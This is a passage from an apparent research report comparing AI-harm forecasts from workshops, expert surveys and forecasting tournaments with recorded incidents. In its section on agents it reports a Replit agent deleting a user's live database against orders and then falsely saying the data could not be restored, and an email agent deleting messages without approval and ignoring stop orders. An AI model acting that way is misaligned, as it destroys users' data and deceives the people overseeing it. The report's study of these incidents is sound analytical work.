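The first widely reported suicide linked to a chatbot came in 2023, when a Belgian widow said that her husband had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with one about climate change. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide. It is hard to establish what a chatbot contributed to a death, since many of these users were already unwell. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not measure how many of them the chatbot made worse.

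No published workshop scenario appears to describe a chatbot that drives its user to self-harm with no attacker involved. The closest is the Army comic *Engineering a Traitor*, in which an AI system gradually distorts a captain's view of the world. Without the hostile state, that story would be quite close to the reported delusions. The UCL delegates discussed the psychological abuse of one person by another and rated it low for harm.

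Other people did see the danger. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 that brief contact with it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". In 2020 the French health company Nabla tested GPT-3 as a medical assistant. When a pretend patient asked whether to kill himself, the reply was that he should. In August 2023, about two years before reports of chatbot-related delusions became common, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis.

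Companies were also slow to warn of the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap had largely omitted the risk of unsafe reliance on their chatbots from their filings.

This kind of harm is also hard to find by testing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, argues that some failures come from the design of the interaction, so evaluators who check one output at a time can't see them. Hundreds of sympathetic replies might keep a lonely teenager away from his friends, even though each reply may be harmless by itself. The study adds that sudden events that can lead to legal action are more likely to be reported publicly. The record of chatbot harm therefore probably overrepresents deaths and lawsuits relative to dependence and isolation, which may be much more common.

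### Invented court citations

In March 2023 lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca filed a brief in New York that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June. By October 2025 a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 400 cases worldwide in which courts had dealt with AI-fabricated material.

Incident collections hold far fewer cases of invented citations than court records do, since newspapers don't report many of the small ones. Courts publish their decisions, so anyone can count these cases and use the count to check the collections for reporting bias. No independent count exists for most other errors by AI systems.

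A model has to invent a court case and a lawyer has to cite it in a filing without looking it up, and Li and colleagues note that preventing either failure would have prevented the harm. They mention a Canadian lawyer in a divorce case who said she had not known that ChatGPT could make things up.

A search of the workshop reports found nothing about courts receiving false legal citations. "Trust Fall", the 2017 story about the doctor in Taiwan, is also broadly about professionals who rely too much on a machine. It would have been a better forecast if the doctor had been too busy to check, but she notices the error and overrules the system.

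DeepMind's Laura Weidinger and colleagues came much closer in December 2021, eleven months before the release of ChatGPT, when they listed 21 risks of language models. One was that false or poor information could cause material harm, for example in medicine or law. Their legal example was people acting on bad advice, and they did not mention invented precedents. Still, this is a mechanism match, because the model produces a plausible falsehood and a user who relies on it is harmed.

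The omission of hallucination looks worse in hindsight than it was. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 960 Americans, found that people were widely aware of hallucination. Few people outside the field had heard of it in 2019, when language models could barely stay on topic for a page.

### Mistaken and biased official decisions

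This problem was already prominent in the news before the first West Point workshop, so identifying it required no foresight. In May 2016, three months before the workshop, the news organisation ProPublica examined software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, the software had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer disputed the analysis, and researchers still disagree about the right measure of fairness.

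In a larger case, an automated system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. The state reviewed about 22,000 of the system's decisions and found that 93% were wrong. In another, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits, partly by using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

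Such errors have continued with newer tools. In February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, after a facial recognition search returned her photograph. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police admitted that Microsoft's Copilot had produced a reference to a football match that never took place. His force had cited the match when it advised keeping Israeli fans away from a game in Birmingham. The force also had other reasons, so the error may not have changed the outcome.

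The best match from a workshop is "A Hole in the Heart", the story in which faulty AI doctors misdiagnose babies across Nigeria. It includes a hidden error, an institution that trusts the system and victims with little power to object. But the team set it in medicine, and nobody seems to have written an equivalent about a benefits office, a police force or a court. Participants from the New York police and the Home Office were well placed to write one.

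An army has no reason to study unemployment benefits, but the College of Policing, which sent people to the UCL workshop, had reason to consider how police use facial recognition. British police were already testing it in public when the delegates met. The delegates considered how criminals might fool the technology, but not the possibility that officers would arrest the wrong person because of it. The organisers had asked about crimes, which don't include arresting someone by mistake.

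### Agents that act against instructions

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, a model that can take actions, such as editing files, as well as produce text. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive apologised.

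Something similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. She asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without it and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. By her account, the agent had lost her original instruction when it compressed a long history to save space.

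More capable models can do more damage. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model took actions that could have harmed a real software project outside the test. The institute says no harm resulted.

The West Point participants anticipated part of this in 2016. On the worksheet for the refrigerator story, the manager cannot override the automated system, but the system works as its designers intended and the false orders cause the trouble. The February 2017 workshop at Arizona State University came closer with sessions on the side effects of an AI system's goals and on people losing control, though those scenarios concerned much greater disasters than a deleted inbox.

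The best early description is in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in June 2016. It uses the example of a cleaning robot that, told only to move a box across a room, might knock over a vase in its path because its goal doesn't mention the vase. The paper also discusses the problem of how a robot can learn by trial and error without trying something disastrous. Lemkin's case is a little different because he had explicitly forbidden the action, but the paper identified the general difficulty that an agent can pursue a task in ways its user would never accept.

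Amodei also co-wrote the Oxford report, so at least one of the people who left accidents out of it knew a great deal about the subject.

### Why the workshops missed them

Security organisations' focus on enemies explains more of the misses than anything else. Johnson lists nine types of threat actor for the 2016 workshop, from vandals to states, all of them hostile. The psychology briefing told participants to consider what these actors want, fear and dream of. Those questions don't help anticipate harm caused by a tired lawyer or a badly designed benefits system.

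A month earlier, in July 2016, the White House and New York University brought experts together in New York to discuss the social and economic effects of AI over the next decade. The meeting's report, AI Now, discussed how biased data could lead to unfair decisions. The two groups could read the same news, but they had different members and questions, so the comparison isn't clean. It still suggests that an expert meeting can find these harms if the organisers ask about them.

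Lists by security specialists have the same gap today. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the ten main risks of applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compares the ranking with thousands of recorded incidents and vulnerabilities. More than a third of those it classified, 2,394 in all, were outside the ranking's scope, including facial recognition that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated. The study attributes this to the way its collection was assembled, not to a fault in the ranking. Leaving out such harms is reasonable for a list of software weaknesses, but a government would be mistaken to use the list as a guide to all AI harm.

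Johnson acknowledges that no workshop of a few days could cover every threat, and says the organisers chose the briefings to focus the discussion. This was sensible, but it meant that much of the selection happened before the participants arrived. One briefing made the opposite point using smoke detectors. Manufacturers set them to go off too often, accepting annoying false alarms to avoid missing a deadly fire. A workshop run on that principle would have collected a long, loose list of threats first and narrowed it later.

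The idea that stories favour dramatic events explains less. It fits the court citations and the benefit decisions, which are less dramatic than a dirty bomb in New York, but it doesn't fit the chatbot cases. A teenager confiding in a chatbot that encourages his death is a dramatic story, and threatcasting asks for stories about a person in a place with a problem. Groups that wrote no stories also had blind spots. The researchers' frameworks, mostly lists and classifications, gave misinformation half the share it has among incidents.

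How analysts select threats after the workshop may matter more than the stories. The analysts of the 2017 threatcasting session kept the threats they found most interesting, so an ordinary clerical error would have had little chance of being included.

Some of the products also did not exist yet. Lawyers could not have pasted ChatGPT's fabrications into a brief in 2017, and agents that manage a person's email are newer still. The companies' filings partly support this explanation. The share of incidents whose risk a company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, and Allmendinger and colleagues found that disclosure of many types of risk grew together after ChatGPT's release. People evidently find it easier to describe a danger once they have used the product.

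But this can't excuse leaving out official decisions, because the systems were already in use. It doesn't fully excuse leaving out chatbots either. By 2015 millions of people in China were talking to Xiaoice, a companion chatbot from Microsoft, and some told reporters that they confided in it. Threatcasting is also meant to describe technology ten years away. Its participants imagined AI doctors replacing human ones across a whole country, which was a greater leap than imagining an unhappy person talking to a chatbot.

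The writers who gave warning deserve credit, but selecting them afterwards makes their foresight look better than it was. Thousands of people have written about the dangers of AI, and for almost any incident someone will have described something similar. Their combined warnings are like a workshop's enormous list, with excellent coverage but a hit rate that nobody could calculate. Weizenbaum's remark about delusions is easy to find now because people went looking for it after the cases occurred.

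The DeepMind list of 2021 is a fairer comparison, since it is a single dated document with only 21 entries. It included discrimination, harm from false information and people trusting a humanlike chatbot too much, so it covered a good part of three of the four kinds of harm. DeepMind had the advantage of writing two to five years after the workshops at West Point, in Oxford and at UCL, and it could try out large language models itself. The list was about systems that produce text, and it barely covered agents that can delete a database.

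## Expert surveys on AI risk set against the same record

A workshop can overlook a danger because none of its few dozen participants thinks of it, or because the most confident speakers steer the discussion elsewhere. Polling thousands of experts separately should reduce both problems, but when the West Point, Oxford and UCL workshops met, the main surveys mostly covered other topics.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, first surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016. It asked mainly when machines would outperform people and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report answers to similar questions asked in late 2019, a few months after the UCL workshop. Their median respondent gave a 2% probability that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad", for example by causing human extinction.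 No one can check such an answer against an incident database, so a comparison with recorded harms has to start in 2023, when AI Impacts added a list of more specific scenarios.

### One answer or several rounds

In a one-off survey, each person answers once without seeing the others' answers. A Delphi study adds further rounds, with the organisers collecting anonymous ratings and reasons, showing everyone the group's results, and letting people change their answers. Participants can then respond to a good argument without knowing whether a famous professor or a junior official made it. They can also correct an answer that came from misreading the question.

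The Delphi method doesn't guarantee accuracy. Researchers at RAND developed it in the 1950s and used it for their 1964 study, whose forecasts did poorly in Mullins's review.

### What AI researchers worried about in 2023

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts tried to survey everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people answered, or 15% of the 18,459 with working addresses. Of these respondents, 1,345 rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table shows the five scenarios that most often drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

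| Scenario | Share concerned | Clearest case since October 2023 | Match | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information spreads, e.g. deepfakes | 86% | Calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice, January 2024 | Mechanism | Fake recording in Slovakia, September 2023 |
| AI manipulates large-scale opinion trends | 79% | Covert influence operations, none shown to have shifted opinion widely | Theme | DCWeekly, 2023 |
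| Dangerous groups make powerful tools, e.g. engineered viruses | 73% | Data theft from at least 17 organisations, 2025 | Theme | None known |
| Authoritarian rulers control their populations | 73% | Chinese operations against government critics, reported 2026 | Mechanism | Automated surveillance in Xinjiang, reported by 2019 |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | No single event could settle this | Not scorable | Not applicable |

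Two of the five scenarios match incidents in mechanism, and both had precedents. The match for authoritarian control is debatable because some of the Chinese operators' targets were outside China. The survey's horizon is 2053, so a final hit rate can't be calculated until then.

The top-ranked scenario fits the later record best. About half of the 2025 AIID incidents counted by Cybernews involved fake audio, video or images. But most of those fakes were used for fraud, while the scenario was about the spread of false information.

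The other six scenarios covered biased decisions, an AI system whose badly set goals cause a catastrophe, people spending less time with one another, and three ways humans might lose work, meaning or control. More than 30% of respondents thought each deserved at least substantial concern. Bias had already been in the news for years. The scenario about human contact overlaps with Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents, but only in theme, because the scenario did not mention vulnerable users or self-harm.

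A separate question was more relevant to the incidents in which agents disobeyed instructions. Asked about the most advanced AI systems of 2043, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. The deletion of a database at Replit arguably fits that description, 18 years early. The prediction was a safe one, though, because researchers had already collected many examples of software doing this in games and simulations.

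Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have rated a scenario as concerning because it seemed likely, disastrous, or both. The ranking by concern is therefore not a forecast of how often each scenario will occur. Someone who feared an engineered virus may still have thought it unlikely, so the absence of such an attack to date doesn't show that the concern was mistaken.

AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Each respondent received one of three versions of the question. The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general, 10% for humans' inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for AI advances within 100 years. The first two versions have no deadline, and the third covers the period to 2123.

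### Volunteers and wording

People who worry about AI may be keener to answer a survey about it, which would bias the results. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying respondents $50 and, according to its *FAQ*, describing the subject in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

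The best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. A strong personal interest in AI risk is probably not why they answered the survey, so the median doesn't depend on people who were already worried. The evidence is weaker for the averages, because a minority with very high estimates can raise them. In 2023 the three averages ranged from 14% to 19%, well above the medians.

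Some groups were still under-represented. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations at 69%. Zhang and colleagues' survey had a 20% response rate, and its respondents were also less cited than those who didn't reply. In the 2023 survey, senior researchers' views on extremely bad outcomes differed little from everyone else's, but that doesn't show whether they would have ranked misinformation or bias differently.

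The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who answers it. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which machines would have a given chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans. It asked others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied an even chance within 34. The combined estimate was 2047 when the question was about every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation.

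Researchers' forecasts about their own field can also change quickly. In the 2022 survey, they estimated an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. About 14 months later, the estimate was 2047. Machine learning researchers are even less likely to have the knowledge needed to predict what criminals, companies and lonely teenagers will do with AI.

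### Three rounds on 24 risks

A more recent study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), used the Delphi method to survey 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and anonymous comments, with AI-written summaries, and could revise their answers. The form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged. About 79% of participants completed all three rounds.

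For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. In an invented example, an expert gives these levels 5, 15, 40, 25 and 15 points, which puts the chance of catastrophic harm at 15%. Numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and weighting them by those points gives an average severity of 3.3.

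The experts did this for two futures. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they make practical and cost-effective efforts. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity under business as usual | Chance of catastrophe under business as usual | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
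| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The surveyed experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe meant more than one million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage to things such as infrastructure, privacy or democracy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks, including cybercrime, already appeared to cost more than that each year.

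Selection may have raised these estimates. Of the 826 experts whose invitations the organisers could track, 20% took part, and others volunteered through a public form. Participants also rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and people who study a danger may worry about it more than other experts do. The number of self-declared experts ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems' lack of transparency. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts had no track record of accurate forecasting.

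### What anyone could check by 2030

Deaths and power cuts will be the easiest to check. Death registrations and estimates of excess mortality would reveal a disaster that killed a million people, although investigators would still have to establish AI's part in it. Grid operators report large blackouts, but the severity scale sets a surprisingly low threshold for these, listing "multiple countries without power" as an example of catastrophic damage. Spain and Portugal both lost power for much of a day in April 2025, for reasons unrelated to AI. If a cyberattack using AI caused a similar blackout before late 2030, a scorer could reasonably call it a catastrophe, even if far fewer than a million people died.

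At the FBI's 2025 figure of $893 million a year, AI-related losses would total about $4.5 billion over five years, far below the threshold. But if only 4.8% of victims complain, as in the research on mass-market fraud, and the others lose as much on average, the total would be about $93 billion. That is probably too high, since people who lose large sums are more likely to complain. Still, whether losses reach the threshold could depend on whether many small frauds count together as one catastrophe. Insurance claims and victim surveys would help estimate the losses but would not settle that question.

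The estimates for power and false information are harder to check. Yearly ratings of countries' political systems can show whether democracy has declined, but not how much AI contributed. Competition between developers would do harm only through some other disaster involving a rushed product, and scorers could disagree about which of the 24 risks to count that disaster under.

More precise questions would avoid some of this, because a scorer would at least know where to look. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel that, in May and June 2026, forecast financial losses from cybercrime and the chance of authoritarian backsliding in the ten largest economies.

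Even perfect data wouldn't settle whether the Delphi panel was right. The five probabilities in the table, plus at least 10% for each of 13 other risks and 5% for each of the last six, imply that an average of at least 2.5 of the 24 risks would become catastrophic by late 2030, whether or not the risks are linked. The chance of no catastrophe in that period would be about 7% at most if the risks were independent, but could be as high as 78% if they could only occur together. Saeri and colleagues think that catastrophes would probably be linked, but they did not ask the experts how closely. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be evidence against the panel's estimates, but nobody can say how strong that evidence would be.

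These figures assume business as usual. If governments adopt new measures and no catastrophe follows, it might be fairer to score the panel on the lower set of probabilities instead.

### Gaps in the questions

The eleven scenarios that AI Impacts put to researchers in October 2023 didn't name fraud, sexual deepfakes, invented court citations or suicides linked to chatbots, though all four had made the news before then. Respondents could add a scenario, but only 115 did. Surveying more people cancels out individuals' random errors but doesn't correct an omission from the questionnaire. Survey organisers therefore influence the results by choosing the scenarios, much as workshop organisers do by choosing the briefings.

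The Delphi study used a far better list, which covers, at least in theme, all the main kinds of harm that the workshops missed. Its 24 risks came from MIT's AI Risk Repository, which by then combined 74 frameworks. They include humiliating or sexual imagery, emotional dependence on AI, discrimination, harm from false information, and systems that act against their users' goals. Some of this coverage comes from broad categories, one of which ranges from plagiarism to blackmail. The experts also saw the list years after many of these harms had begun. The list was better because it drew on wide reading, not because of the number of people polled, and a workshop could start from the same list.

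Experts didn't necessarily consider a listed risk serious. When each of the 272 experts chose the three risks that worried them most, over-reliance on AI and its unsafe use came eighth of 24. It came 20th in average severity among those who claimed expertise. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not capture everything that worries people. A single suicide and 99 deaths fall at the same level on that scale, and a catastrophe requires more than a million deaths. The UCL delegates had similarly rated stalking low for harm because it affects one person at a time.

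The experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% put among their top three risks. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026 matches the cyber part of that risk in mechanism, although Anthropic had reported a precedent in August 2025. None of the known attacks came close to the catastrophic threshold.

Surveys cover harms without an attacker, such as bias, inequality and isolation, better than workshops do. They also produce numbers that others can compare over time. Workshops can provide more detail. The report by Europol, UNICRI and Trend Micro described criminals who fabricate sexual images of a child and demand money. Police or a school could prepare for that, but they would learn much less from a survey item about "deepfakes".

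The Delphi experts' written comments are sometimes more specific than their ratings. One expert warned about evidence that Meta's chatbot had started erotic conversations with minors, but that evidence came from a news report. The average severity score also doesn't show which harm the expert had in mind.

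## Forecasting tournaments and statistical projections of AI incidents

The experts in the 2025 Delphi study gave probabilities but had no record of how accurate such probabilities tend to be. Forecasting tournaments build that record by collecting probabilities from many people and scoring them once the answers are known. Each question has a deadline and a stated source for the answer. A tournament could ask whether victims will report more than $25 billion in losses to the FBI for 2026, but not whether AI will make crime worse, which is too vague to score. The FBI publishes the loss figure every year, so nobody has to judge whether a scenario and an incident are similar enough.

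### Scoring a probability

The best-known measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

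In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people selected for a measured record of accurate forecasts, had given it 2.3%. Scored by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, the experts got 0.835 and the superforecasters 0.955. If AI had fallen short, the scores would have been 0.007 and 0.001. The superforecasters' lower probability therefore made their score 0.12 worse than the experts', but would have made it less than 0.01 better if AI had fallen short.

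The formula also gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming to be certain that it will happen would raise the expected score to 0.30, which is worse.

Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to score. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 5% scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.0001, so telling them apart takes many questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly. They suggest also rewarding people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. That gives quick feedback, but it rewards agreement with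 forecasters who may be wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what AI later achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

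| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields.

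The institute also polled educated members of the public, which gives the tournament a baseline that threat workshops lack. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

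Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple rules such as always predicting no change. A forecaster who follows that rule will score very well on questions about new kinds of attack until one occurs.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-run risk deserved more trust. The two groups disagreed widely about AI. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, against 0.38% for superforecasters. Short-run accuracy gave little reason to favour either side, because its correlations with beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero.

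More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and experts at 9%. Naming one person as judge makes a vague question easy to score, but the answer then depends on that person's opinion.

### Metaculus and later contests

Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts made by volunteers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament there on AI progress, with prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated scores on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias.

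About 70% of the combined forecasts beat a guess that spread the probability evenly over the possible range, but the average score was well below the site's usual level. The questions may have been harder or attracted less careful forecasters. Prieto also doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress at all. One set tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

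A smaller contest in 2021 had a similar result. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on benchmarks including MATH. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the actual MATH score of 50.3% was far into the upper tail of their predictions. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in the follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts' predictions were even lower.

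A different group of forecasters was doing better by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was much too low, at 62% against an actual 82%. Some had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny.

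### The few forecasts of AI harm

All these questions concern what AI can do or how fast the field is growing. A model's ability to solve hacking exercises doesn't show how many hospitals criminals will attack with it. No tournament appears to have resolved a substantial set of questions about harm caused by AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that too few forecasts about artificial general intelligence have resolved to show which forecasters to trust. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that other safety-critical fields already forecast incidents routinely.

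The 2025 survey came closest, with a question on whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were under the company's 2023 definitions.

| Would OpenAI's risk level rise in 2025? | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
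| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill. Many forecasters had argued that models would not invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI considers that correct so far. But a model could also reach the high level by giving people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known kind of threat, and the forecasters were wrong about that. Even these questions covered only how dangerous a model is, and a model can reach the high level without anyone being hurt.

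Most forecasts of actual harm from AI have yet to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In May and June 2026, it asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The institute reports that experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, assuming it happens, would come by 2035. They gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. If that figure rests on the same assumption, the overall chance by 2031 is roughly 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

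The Delphi experts were far more pessimistic. Under business as usual, they gave dangerous AI capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Their wider definition of damage may explain part of the difference, but the two panels can hardly both be right.

Scorers will need a rule for deciding when an event is "AI-driven". The US strike on an Iranian primary school shows the difficulty, since nobody has established how much AI contributed to it.

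Forecasts of cybercrime losses will be much easier to check, and the 2026 figure should be available in 2027. The panel's experts expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, they expected $46 billion and $70 billion respectively. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022, when they were $10.3 billion, to 2025. If that trend continued, they would reach about $27 billion in 2026 and $87 billion in 2031, so both of the experts' 2031 forecasts are below the trend. The figures cover all cyber-enabled crime, so an accurate forecast would not show that anyone had understood AI's share of it.

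Few questions on public forecasting sites concern recorded AI incidents. An exception is Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question from the drug company Roche about health-related events in the OECD monitor between February and May 2026. The monitor had recorded 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025. At one point the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to a total between 105 and 134, and 2% to 165 or more. Another year of growth at the same rate would have produced 180. The probability of the 105 to 134 range had jumped by 52.5 percentage points in a day, so probably only a few people had made forecasts.

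Some predictions have deadlines but no probabilities. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes forecasts that a US regulator or exchange will blame an abnormal share price movement on retail investors' AI agents, and that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model. The report's publishers grade their predictions every year, which makes them more accountable than most workshop organisers, but readers can't tell whether they considered the theft almost certain or just possible.

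### Projecting the incident count

Another approach extrapolates from past incidents instead of relying on expert judgement. In 2025 a team at an AI forecasting hackathon fitted statistical models to the AI Incident Database (AIID) and projected that yearly incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030.

The team predicted the total with Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of separate events. In simplified form:

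ln(expected incidents) = *a* + *b* × year + *c* × years since 2021

The last term is zero before 2021 and afterward lets growth speed up, as it did in the database. Because the left side is a logarithm, each further year multiplies the expected count by the same factor, about 1.45 in the team's median projection. This takes the total from 302 incidents in 2025 to 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030. Another model divided each year's total among seven kinds of risk, giving extra weight to those that had recently surged. The team then ran many simulations with varied assumptions, which gave a range of about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents for 2030.

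The 6- to 11-fold figure comes from dividing that range by 215, which the team gave as the total for 2025. But the team also gave 215 as the total for 2024, and had projected 302 for 2025. Dividing by 302 gives a 4- to 8-fold rise, and dividing by the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI later reported for 2025 gives a 3.5- to 7-fold rise.

To test the method, the team predicted the totals for 2022, 2023 and 2024 using only data from earlier years. The model gave 91, 120 and 204, against recorded totals of 98, 149 and 215. Its average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple projection of recent growth. All three predictions were too low, as was the one for 2025. The team also adjusted the width of its ranges until they included all three test years, so those years don't test whether the ranges are reliable.

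The projection of 438 incidents for 2026 looks too low if one counts incidents by when editors added them to the AI Incident Database and, for now, too high if one counts them by when they happened. The database added incidents 1362 to 1470 in its roundup for February to April, and the newest on its front page at some point in September was number 1697. At that pace, editors would add about 500 incidents in a full year. But the team behind the projection sorted incidents by when they happened. Of the first 122 incidents that Atherton lists for May to July, 72 are dated 2026, 47 are older and three are undated. If that share is typical, the database will hold only about 300 incidents from 2026 at the end of the year, though later additions will raise that figure.

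### What the count measures

The projection assumes that reporting stays much the same, but a small group of people largely determines how much gets reported. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found that 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, or 84%. The hackathon team noted that one person had compiled half of the reports. If a few contributors lost interest, the curve could flatten while harm kept growing. Atherton's search through Kosovo's local press raised the count instead, adding at least 15 incidents in one quarter.

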